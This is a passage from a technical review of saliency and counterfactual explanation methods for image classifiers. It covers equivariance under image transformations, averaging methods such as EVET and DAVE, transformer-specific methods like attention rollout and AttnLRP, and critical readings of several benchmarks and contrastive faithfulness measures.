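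A faithful map has to follow the image only if the classifier itself ignores the transformation, meaning that f(gx) = f(x) for every image. For the gradient, the proof is short. If g only moves pixels around, differentiating both sides gives

$$g^{\top}\nabla f(gx)=\nabla f(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla f(gx)=g\,\nabla f(x)$$

because $g^{\top}$ puts the pixels back where they were.

The condition also has to hold for every image near x, since two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes there. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar followed a network designed to favour invariance to rotations and reflections, and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the equivariance of its gradients collapsed.

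A classifier may use different evidence for a photograph and its mirror image even when it gives the same answer for both. For example, flipping a photograph of a horse reverses the text of any copyright tag in it. A classifier might rely on the tag in the original and on the horse in the flipped copy, and output "horse" both times. Faithful maps of the two pictures would then differ, and their average would mark both the tag and the horse, misrepresenting the evidence used for each picture.

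Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that gradient and perturbation methods are equivariant for an invariant classifier under two further conditions. First, the transformation must leave any reference image unchanged, which is true of a black image but not of the random ones that some methods use. Second, the transformation must only rearrange pixels. The plain flip does this, but EVET's other six transformations involve scaling, rotation or shear, which blend neighbouring pixels.

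They also propose a repair, which is to average the explanation over the whole group:

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}e(gx)$$

This is symmetrisation. They tried it on concept explanations for heartbeat recordings and pictures of clothing, and invariance rose steadily as they added transformations, until it was perfect with the full group. The formula doesn't move anything back, so with saliency maps it would pile up copies of the object in different places. The corresponding average for saliency maps is

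$$e_{\text{eq}}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}e(gx)$$

A plain average is exactly equivariant if combining any two transformations in G gives another member of G. EVET's set doesn't meet this condition, because two 10° rotations make a 20° rotation, which isn't in the set. However, if the original image is included, the eight copies form flipped pairs, so flipping the image would exactly flip a plain average of their explanations. EVET also filters and weights the copies, so its result may not flip exactly if the classifier treats the two orientations differently.

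### Stable maps and faithful maps

Oh and colleagues also turn the idea into a test, the stability index. It compares the map of an image with the mapped-back map of a transformed copy, and averages the result over a dataset D:

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left(1-\frac{\lVert J(x)-T^{-1}(J(T(x)))\rVert}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

N is the number of pixels, and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences. On VOC, the index was 0.909 for Grad-CAM, 0.879 for the gradient, 0.863 for extremal perturbations and 0.754 for Fong and Vedaldi's earlier mask search. EVET raised the index, even for transformations other than the seven it uses.

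Mostly dark maps almost always get a high index, even when they mark different pixels. If two maps each mark 1% of the pixels with no overlap, they differ on 2% of the pixels and the index is 1 − √0.02 = 0.86, close to the gradient's 0.879.

Correlation gives a very different impression. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, changed ImageNet photographs by increasing amounts and tracked both the class probability and the correlation between maps. They divided the area under the correlation curve by the area under the probability curve, so a score of 1 means that the maps were as stable as the predictions. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 and 391 correctly classified photographs:

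| Method | Brightness | Rotation | Scaling | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.246 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.229 | 0.327 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.819 | 0.866 | 0.875 |
| Relevance propagation (most stable of three rule mixes) | 0.923 | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.792 |

By this measure, gradient maps are very unstable under rotations to which the classifier is mostly robust. Training the network with more varied augmentation made almost no difference, at least for changes in brightness.

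Guided backpropagation is the most stable method under every geometric change in the table, but its maps largely trace edges, which turn with the photograph. It did poorly when Tětková and Hansen blackened the highest-rated pixels, while relevance propagation did well on both the stability and pixel-blackening tests. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that, in the extreme case, minimising a map's sensitivity to the image produces a constant map that explains nothing.

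A moderate amount of smoothing can still help. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures faithfulness by how well a map φ predicts the effect of a random change I to the image:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\varphi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

As the smoothing radius of SmoothGrad increased from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits, the maps became steadily less sensitive. Infidelity fell and then rose, so the smoothest maps were not the most faithful.

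Sarpong and Commey argue that the real conflict is between fidelity at one image and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports results that show this trade-off for MeTFA, another wrapper for saliency methods. MeTFA slightly lowers some methods' scores on the usual faithfulness tests but clearly raises them on versions of the tests that allow for noise. An EVET map is likewise best read as describing how the classifier handles a scene across small changes of view. That may be what a user wants, but it isn't the same as explaining the decision on one photograph.

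### Other ways to combine the maps

Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues, in *Augmented Grad-CAM*, make use of the differences between maps rather than the agreement. Moving a photograph slightly shifts the object relative to Grad-CAM's coarse grid, so each copy adds some information about where the edges of the bright region lie. They compute 100 maps, from the original and 99 rotated and shifted copies, and search for the high-resolution map h that best accounts for all of them:

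$$\min_h\ \frac12\sum_l\lVert D A_l h-g_l\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(h)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$$

$A_l$ applies transformation l, D shrinks the result to the size of the grid, and $g_l$ is the Grad-CAM map for that copy. TV(h) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckled maps. The weights λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties.

They then used the maps to draw boxes around ImageNet objects. The error was 59.08% with a single Grad-CAM map and 57.25% with the combined one. Taking the brightest value at each pixel gave 58.17%. A plain average of the 100 mapped-back maps gave 59.64%, slightly worse than the single map. The networks and tests differ from EVET's, but this result is a reason to doubt that averaging alone produced EVET's localisation gains.

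If the copies are random, a user also needs to know how many to make. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study this for noise and colour changes. If a pixel's value always lies in a range of width R, then the average over m independent copies is within t of its long-run value, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

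$$m\ \ge\ \frac{R^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

They prove that, whatever the network's weights, R is at most 1 for the version of relevance propagation that passes on only positive contributions. Their bound for the gradient grows with the size of the weights in every layer.

With R = 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability requires 185 copies. That guarantee is very loose. The relevance of all the pixels adds up to at most 1, so the average pixel in a 224 × 224 image has a value of at most about 0.00002, which is far smaller than an error of 0.1.

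Binder and colleagues averaged explanations from a ResNet-50 over two separate sets of 25 noisy copies and compared the averages. The gap was 447 times as large for squared gradients as for relevance propagation, but most of that reflects the larger numbers in gradient maps. After the maps were scaled to the same overall magnitude, the ratio was 2.2. Against a second version of relevance propagation, which also passes on negative contributions, it was 1.0. EVET always uses the same seven transformations, so it has no sampling error of this kind, but its result depends on which seven are chosen.

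### DAVE

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, build the same kind of averaging into a method for vision transformers. Many steps in a transformer multiply the input by something that itself depends on the input, such as attention weights. The simplest example is f(x) = x · x, with the first x acting as the weight. At x = 3 the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so Input×Gradient gives 18, twice the output. The excess comes from counting how the weight would change. DAVE holds the weight fixed at 3, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. For a whole layer F(X) = L(X)X + B, the derivative is

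$$DF=L(X)+\big(DL(X)\big)X$$

and DAVE keeps only L(X). Multiplying these terms through all the layers gives a single array of weights, W(X), for the class score.

Maps made from W still show the grid of patches into which the transformer cuts the image. DAVE therefore averages W over 50 random copies, which it flips half the time, rotates by up to 20°, shifts by up to a tenth of the image and covers with noise:

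$$\mathrm{DAVE}(X)=\mathbb E_{\tau,\varepsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X+\varepsilon))\big)\Big]\odot X$$

The patch grid stays fixed in the frame while each transformation τ moves the object. Undoing τ in each explanation lines the object up again but shifts the grid, so averaging the explanations blurs the grid.

On the grid pointing game with the transformer ViT-B/16, DAVE scored 60.2% and the next best method scored 58.4%. With DeiT-III, a newer transformer, the scores were 65.8% and 53.8%. On the energy-based pointing game with ViT-B/16, however, a version of relevance propagation for transformers scored 80.8%, higher than DAVE's 78.6%.

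Wróbel and colleagues also removed the least important pixels first, and the class probability fell less with DAVE than with the other methods. But in Trędowicz and colleagues' comparison with SEAMS, DAVE did badly when the most important pixels were removed first. It seems better at identifying pixels the classifier doesn't need than those it relies on. It's unclear how much the geometric averaging contributes, because Wróbel and colleagues illustrate its effect with example maps but don't score it separately.

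### Training the classifier to use the same evidence

Unstable maps may accurately reflect an unstable classifier. *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* proves that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's. Averaging the maps does not change the model, whereas Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the model itself in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*.

They divide each training photograph into 16 regions and add regions one at a time to a black image, choosing whichever best supports the class, until the class probability reaches 0.7. They then transform the photograph, for example by flipping it, and fine-tune the network to prefer the corresponding regions in the same order:

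$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,g\,(L_{\text{order}}+L_{\text{stop}})$$

$L_{\text{order}}$ penalizes any other region that scores higher than the corresponding one, and $L_{\text{stop}}$ applies a penalty if the chosen regions no longer reach 0.7. The switch g is 1 only for photographs that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area.

On 100 ImageNet classes with ViT-B/16, the overlap between the chosen regions before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell only from 93.60% to 93.32%. Two older training methods, which align gradient-based maps, left the overlap at 0.14 and 0.13. With a ResNet-50, accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled photographs rose by an average of 0.55 percentage points. That gain is small, but measuring it doesn't require an explanation method, so it is the best evidence that the network itself became more consistent.

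The insertion score rose from 0.450 to 0.684 and the deletion score fell from 0.136 to 0.052. These gains are harder to interpret, because $L_{\text{stop}}$ trains the network to recognise objects from a few regions on a black background, which is very close to what the insertion test measures. Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method not used in the training, gave mixed results. Its pointing-game hit rate went from 86.6% to 86.4% on ViT-B/16, and from 49.1% to 55.9% on the larger ViT-L/16. The preprint still contains drafting notes, so some of its numbers may change. As with adversarial training, the new maps also describe a new classifier, so they can't explain the old one's predictions.

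### Averaging counterfactuals

Oh and colleagues tested EVET only on saliency methods, and the studies of Augmented Grad-CAM and DAVE don't cover counterfactuals either. Averaging over transformed copies should work better for some kinds of counterfactual than for others.

Region-based counterfactuals are the easier case. A method such as SEDC could search each transformed copy for a set of segments whose removal changes the class, and EVET could map these sets back onto the original. Averaging them gives the share of copies in which each region appeared. This is a reasonable map of the regions involved, but it may no longer be a counterfactual. In the earlier example of a photograph with two sufficient sets of five patches, removing any of 25 pairs of patches changes the class. If the copies produced these pairs at random, every patch would average 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 would select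 nothing. It would be safer to keep EVET's filter but, instead of averaging, try each mapped-back set on the original photograph and report the smallest that changes its class.

Generated counterfactuals don't average well. If one edited face has a closed mouth and another has a slight frown, their mean is a blurred overlay of both. This image is off-distribution and may not change the classifier's decision even if both edited faces did. Averaging only the differences from the original photograph would avoid the overlay, but it would produce a heatmap of where the edits fell, without the altered image that made the counterfactual useful. It is better to undo the transformation on each edited copy, run the result through the classifier, and check whether the same feature changed every time.

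## Vision transformers and a benchmark of thirteen methods on eight networks

Averaging explanations over copies of an image can't fix a method that doesn't suit the network it explains. Researchers designed most saliency methods for convolutional networks, but transformers combine information from across an image differently. Some of these methods work on transformers after small changes, while others do worse than a random guess at finding the object. Researchers have also designed methods specifically for transformers, but studies disagree about how good they are.

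### Why convolutional methods can fail

Grad-CAM needs the gradient of the class score at the last feature maps. In a standard vision transformer (ViT), this gradient is exactly zero at the last patch tokens because only the classification token reaches the final layer, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They apply Grad-CAM to the last layer's attention weights instead, while other researchers apply it to the patch tokens just before the last block. Researchers call both versions Grad-CAM, although the maps can differ.

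Relevance propagation can produce very large values at skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the input is 1,000 and the output is −999, the sum is 1, and the basic rule splits one unit of relevance into 1,000 and −999. The total is still 1, but the two large values obscure everything else in the map. Attention multiplies attention weights by token contents, and crediting both with the whole product doubles the total relevance. DAVE avoids this double counting.

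### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout for text models. Each layer has an attention matrix $A_l$, averaged over the several attention calculations ("heads") that run in parallel. Row i gives the share that token i takes from every token. Because the skip connection also carries each token's own content forward, rollout mixes in the identity matrix I and multiplies the layers together:

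$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12 A_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

The saliency map is the classification token's row of R. The multiplication adds up the contributions of all routes from a patch to that token. A route with shares of 0.4 in one layer and 0.3 in the next contributes 0.12.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. Rollout's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13.

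Rollout gives the same map for every class because its formula contains only attention weights, and the weights that separate classes are in the final classification layer. Suppose an image has a cat in one patch and a dog in another, and the classification token of a one-layer transformer gives the cat patch an attention weight of 0.75 and the dog patch 0.25. With a weight of 1, each patch would add 4 to its own animal's logit and nothing to the other's, so the logits are 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Rollout gives the cat patch 0.375 and the dog patch 0.125 for both classes, so the map for "dog" mostly marks the cat.

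*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout reflects how the network routes information more closely than gradient methods do. That may be true, but showing where information went is different from showing how it affected a class score.

### Adding the class

Chefer and colleagues keep rollout's multiplication but replace the attention weights with a quantity that depends on the target class:

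$$\bar A_l=I+\mathbb E_h\big[(\nabla A_l\odot R_l)^+\big]$$

Here $\nabla A_l$ is the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention weights, $R_l$ is the relevance that reaches those weights, $\mathbb E_h$ is the average over heads, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The method also rescales the relevance at each skip connection and matrix product to keep the total constant. In the cat and dog example, the gradient of the dog logit is 0 for the cat patch and 4 for the dog patch, so the map for "dog" marks only the dog.

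They tested the maps on the ImageNet validation set by masking pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. When they masked the most important pixels first, the area was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 34.1% for Grad-CAM (lower is better). When they masked the least important pixels first, it was 54.2%, 53.1% and 41.5% (higher is better). Their method's lead over rollout is modest, even though it has the advantage of using class information.

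A later version from the same group drops the relevance term and multiplies the gradient by the attention weight. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that this version ignores evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM++ does.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP extends relevance propagation to every operation in a transformer. In a product of an attention weight and a token value, each gets half of the relevance, because the product would be zero without either. The harder case is the softmax that turns raw attention scores $x_i$ into weights $s_i$. Achtibat and colleagues approximate it with a straight line at the current scores, which gives

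$$R_i^{\text{in}}=x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}}-s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

A softmax turns raw scores of 1.1 and 0 into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If all the relevance, 1 unit, arrives at the larger weight, the first score gets 1.1 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.27 and the second gets 0. The other 0.73 goes to a constant term that belongs to neither score. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs can't be responsible for all of its output.

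On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP had the best result in its own paper's masking test, at 6.19, but its softmax rule contributed little to that score. An older method that sends no relevance through the softmax scored 2.53 on its own and 6.06 with the noise-reducing rule that AttnLRP uses for the linear layers. *Revisiting LRP* adds that relevance propagation for transformers has ignored positional encoding, the part of the input that gives each patch's position, so some relevance is still lost.

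### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods under fixed settings. Six use gradients: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP, which is another name for Expected Gradients. The others are Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, attention rollout, AttnLRP, occlusion, RISE and LIME. The test images were 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines, and each method explained the network's own prediction. The benchmark measures faithfulness, localization, stability, speed and the concentration of the maps.

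Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, because the other transformers lack the classification token that rollout uses, and AttnLRP has no rules for their kinds of attention. The table shows location scores for three of the methods that ran on all eight networks. The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest pixel is inside the object's box, and energy is the share of the map's brightness inside the object's outline.

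| Network | How it combines information | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention among all patches | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | attention within shifting windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
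| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention, a cheaper form without softmax | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The boxes are so large that a random point falls inside the box 61% of the time, so Grad-CAM did worse than chance on EfficientViT-B2. The large boxes also inflate good scores. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B with only 51% of its energy inside the object's outline. Nishankar and colleagues calculated energy for only six of the 13 methods, and none of the six put more than 60% inside the outline on any network. An even map would put 18% there. Energy outside the object isn't always an error, since a network may use the background.

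Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure to linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image. This could leave the final features too uniform for Grad-CAM to locate anything. In 20 images, those features varied about half as much across positions in EfficientViT as in Swin-B (0.29 against 0.56). This fits their explanation, but both networks with linear attention come from the same family, so something else about that family could be responsible.

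### Do rankings carry over?

The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings of the methods and 0 would mean unrelated rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that a ranking made on a convolutional network poorly predicts the ranking on a transformer.

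These correlations are for the pointing game, and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ account for much of the disagreement. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without those two methods raises the average from 0.35 to 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 from 0.17 to 0.87. Near-ties also lower the correlations. On MobileViT-v2, the other nine methods all scored between 0.88 and 0.92, so their order means little. These results are therefore much stronger evidence that class activation maps transfer badly to some transformers than that rankings in general transfer badly.

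### Faithfulness and stability scores

Faithfulness correlation masks a random set S of pixels and compares the total importance of those pixels with the fall in the class score. If e is the map and $x_S$ the image with S masked, repeating this for many sets gives

$$\mathrm{FC}=\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}e_i,\; f(x)-f(x_S)\Big)$$

Faithfulness estimate is a similar correlation, but it takes the pixels in groups, in order of importance. On the toy bird, with one patch per group, the falls in score are (0, 0, 1). The gradient's map (0, 0, 1) gets 1, the best possible value, and the Integrated Gradients map (1.5, 1.5, 1) gets −1, the worst.

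Max-sensitivity measures stability as the largest change in the map when the image changes by at most a small amount r. Up to a scaling factor, it is

$$\mathrm{MS}=\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le r}\lVert e(x+\varepsilon)-e(x)\rVert$$

Faithfulness correlation couldn't separate the methods (p = 0.57), whose averages all fell between −0.072 and 0.085. The settings explain much of this, because each image was tested with only 20 sets of 224 pixels, and each set covered just 0.4% of the image. A correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically differs from zero by about 0.23, and the scores for single images varied by 0.22 to 0.25. The null result therefore shows that the test was too weak at these settings, not that the methods are equally faithful.

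The faithfulness estimate came closer to separating them, with p = 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for testing five measures. But Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, so the result for one network is a poor guide to the result for another.

The methods differed much more clearly in stability. On ViT-B/16, max-sensitivity was 0.09 for rollout, 0.19 for RISE, 0.93 for AttnLRP and 2.69 for the plain gradient. Rollout was stable partly because its maps were nearly flat. Grad-CAM++ rose from 0.19 on ResNet-50 to 17.18 on ViT-B/16. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was 2.0 but the worst case was 523, so a few images dominate the average.

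The coefficient in Grad-CAM++, $1/(2+g_{ij}\sum A)$, may explain how this happens. After a ReLU, the activations A can't be negative, so the denominator is at least 2 wherever the gradient is positive. Transformer tokens can be negative, so the denominator can approach zero and the coefficient can become very large. Nishankar and colleagues think attention among all patches makes this more likely, because Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM on Swin-B and PVT-v2-B2.

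Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per image, Integrated Gradients 480, RISE 670, LIME 1,488 and occlusion 11,011. Some of the shorter times look unreliable, because SmoothGrad averages many gradients but took 21 milliseconds, less than the 32 for a single plain gradient.

### Limits of the benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. For methods with signed values, such as AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients, this treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. In the class activation map with cells of 8, −4, 2 and 2 for "dog", the −4 cell would rank as the second most important, although masking it would raise the dog score. A signed method's poor faithfulness score may therefore be due to the removal of the signs.

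The benchmark used a single random seed and only one network of most kinds. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so differences in size could explain some of the gaps. The software also matters, since Grad-CAM's average max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main experiment and 0.27 in the rerun, which used different code.

The sample may also have been smaller than stated. For PVT-v2-B2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and the two EfficientViTs, 53 of the 55 pointing game scores are multiples of 0.02, as expected with 50 images per network but not with 1,000. The faithfulness correlations for these networks also scatter around zero by about 0.036, which is close to the 0.033 expected by chance with 50 images and well above the 0.007 expected with 1,000. Even with 50 images, Grad-CAM's fall to 0.55 is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could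 be.

### Agreement with other comparisons

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, tested ten methods on three standard transformers. They found that random maps often did as well as real ones on the usual masking scores, and that Integrated Gradients was best when the most important pixels went first and worst when the least important did. Their alternative, SaCo, divides the pixels into ten groups by importance and masks each group separately. If $s_i$ is the total importance of group i, with group 1 the most important, then

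$$\mathrm{SaCo}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\pm(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|}$$

The sign is positive if masking group i lowers the class probability at least as much as masking group j, and negative otherwise. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one about 0.

The table lists these results alongside those of three other studies. Achtibat and colleagues' score is the difference between the results of masking the least important patches first and masking the most important patches first.

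| Method | Chefer and colleagues, most important first (lower is better) | Achtibat and colleagues (higher is better) | Wu and colleagues, SaCo (higher is better) | Nishankar and colleagues, faithfulness estimate on ViT-B/16 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | – | 6.19 | – | −0.025 |
| Rollout with gradient × attention | – | 2.60 | 0.456 | – |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 17.0 | – | 0.390 | – |
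| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 1.31 | 0.245 | −0.120 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | 1.54 | 0.165 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 0.27 | 0.114 | 0.013 |

All three older studies found that adding class gradients improves rollout and that rollout beats Grad-CAM. Wu and colleagues also found that last-layer attention scored 0.184, that combining all the layers raised this to 0.245, and that adding gradients to the last layer instead raised it to 0.378. In the 2026 benchmark, rollout ranks below Grad-CAM, but this doesn't directly contradict the older studies, because they applied Grad-CAM to attention weights and the benchmark applied it to patch tokens.

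AttnLRP's ranking is much less settled. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, tested it on a transformer that classifies photographs of Mexican buildings. AttnLRP had a better deletion score than rollout (0.315 against 0.345, where lower is better) but a far worse insertion score (0.552 against 0.848, where higher is better). Integrated Gradients showed the same split between the two tests on ResNet-50, so the choice of test may explain more of the disagreement about AttnLRP than the choice of network does.

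The largest comparison is LATEC, presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It covers 17 methods and 20 measures on photographs, medical scans and 3D shapes, using both convolutional networks and transformers. Klein and colleagues found that measures of the same property often rank a method very differently. For occlusion, Input×Gradient and Score-CAM, the measures agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. The type of network had little effect on how much the measures disagreed, but this does not show whether a method's rank changes between networks.

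Expected Gradients ranked highest in LATEC. In the 2026 benchmark, it was the only method with a positive faithfulness estimate on all eight networks, although the estimates were as low as 0.02, and it was significantly less stable than RISE. The two studies disagree on SmoothGrad. Klein and colleagues found that adding it to other methods did not make them substantially more stable but did make their maps more concentrated. Nishankar and colleagues found SmoothGrad more stable but less concentrated than the plain gradient on every network.

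## Saliency maps and counterfactuals compared on the same classifiers

These benchmarks all compare saliency maps with each other. Comparing a map with a counterfactual is harder because people use a map to find out what supported a class, and a counterfactual to find out what change to the image would make the classifier predict a different one. The two answers can involve different parts of the image.

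Suppose the toy bird classifier also has a score for "plane", and the wings count equally towards both classes:

$$s_{\text{bird}}=3\min(1,a+b)+c,\qquad s_{\text{plane}}=3\min(1,a+b)+0.5$$

The full picture scores 4 for "bird" and 3.5 for "plane". Integrated Gradients with a black baseline credits each wing with 1.5 of the bird score and the beak with 1. Blackening the wings first, as this ranking suggests, gives a better deletion score than blackening the beak first. But blackening only the beak changes the answer to "plane" (bird 3, plane 3.5), while blackening both wings leaves it at "bird" (bird 1, plane 0.5). An explanation that marks the wings would therefore do better on a deletion test, and one that marks the beak would do better on a test that counts changed decisions, although both are right about the classifier.

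### Matching the map to the question

Elisha and colleagues think that much of the confusion about saliency maps comes from leaving the question unstated. Their taxonomy sorts maps by reference frame (a class on its own, or a class in contrast to an alternative) and by granularity (a single class such as "sports car", or a group such as "car"). Many existing methods can produce all of these maps if they explain a combination of scores instead of one score. Each contrastive or group question gets its own measure:

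| Question | Score to explain | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Why sports car and not convertible? | one class minus the other | Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | the class minus the sum of the others | Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) |
| Why car? | sum over the group | Pointwise Group Score (PGS) |
| Why car and not truck? | one group's sum minus the other's | Contrastive Group Score (CGS) |

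In the toy example, the bird score minus the plane score is c − 0.5. The gradient and Integrated Gradients both give (0, 0, 1) for that difference, so a contrastive map marks the beak, as the counterfactual does.

To calculate the measures, Elisha and colleagues blacken the highest-rated 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and take the area under the resulting curve. If $x_\alpha$ is the image with a share α blackened, $f_k$ the probability of class k, A the network's first choice, B a similar class, and $G_A$ and $G_B$ two groups, then

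$$\mathrm{CCS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{CGC}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\Big[\tfrac12\big(f_A(x)-f_A(x_\alpha)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2|G_A|}\sum_{k\in G_A}\big(f_k(x_\alpha)-f_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{PGS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\Big[\tfrac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k\in G_A}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{CGS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\Big[\tfrac{1}{2|G_A|}\sum_{k\in G_A}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2|G_B|}\sum_{k\in G_B}\big(f_k(x_\alpha)-f_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

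CCS blackens the pixels that favour B over A, so A should still score higher than B afterwards. In CGC, $G_A$ excludes A itself, and the score rises when A loses probability and similar classes gain it. PGS is the average loss across a group, and CGS combines one group's loss with the other's gain.

The experiments covered three datasets, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, with five methods for each kind of network. Elisha and colleagues count ten methods, but one of them, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), appears in both groups. It extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network. These are the ImageNet results for one network of each kind, and higher is better:

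| Network | Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | IIA | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 | 36.42 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 | 32.51 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 | 31.66 |
| ResNet-50 | SHAP (Expected Gradients) | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 | 26.90 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 | 23.53 |
| ViT-B | IIA | 20.12 | 4.51 | 39.24 | 29.76 |
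| ViT-B | Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 18.47 | 4.07 | 37.21 | 27.13 |
| ViT-B | Their later version | 18.24 | 3.99 | 36.59 | 26.71 |
| ViT-B | Rollout with gradients | 14.66 | 3.15 | 30.20 | 22.59 |
| ViT-B | Grad-CAM on attention | 12.49 | 2.70 | 26.81 | 20.63 |

IIA came first on all the new measures, and three of the four researchers behind the taxonomy also helped develop IIA. On CDROP, an older contrastive measure, IIA came only third among the convolutional methods. The four researchers take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, but it could equally mean that IIA is worse at contrast than the new measures suggest.

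The four measures also rank the methods almost identically. Across the twelve combinations of dataset and network, the order changed only once, when Grad-CAM and Score-CAM swapped places on PGS. No method in the experiments was good at one question and bad at another, although the taxonomy gives convincing reasons to think the questions are different.

The measures themselves have problems. The network's first choice starts ahead of B, so a map that marked only irrelevant background would keep it ahead and get a good CCS. The published PGS and CGS values are also too high for their formulas. Every group has at least five classes, and all class probabilities add up to 1, so an average over a group can't exceed 20%, but the highest published values are 46.57 and 36.56. Perhaps the code sums the group's probabilities instead of averaging them. Either way, the measures have different scales,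 which undermines the paper's conclusion that groups are easier to explain than single classes.

Even the ordinary deletion scores are hard to reconcile with earlier work. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet with a black fill, Elisha and colleagues report 18.45 for Integrated Gradients and 14.73 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Zhang and McMillan found that Integrated Gradients scored much better than Grad-CAM on the same network and dataset.

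### What a map's numbers cannot guarantee

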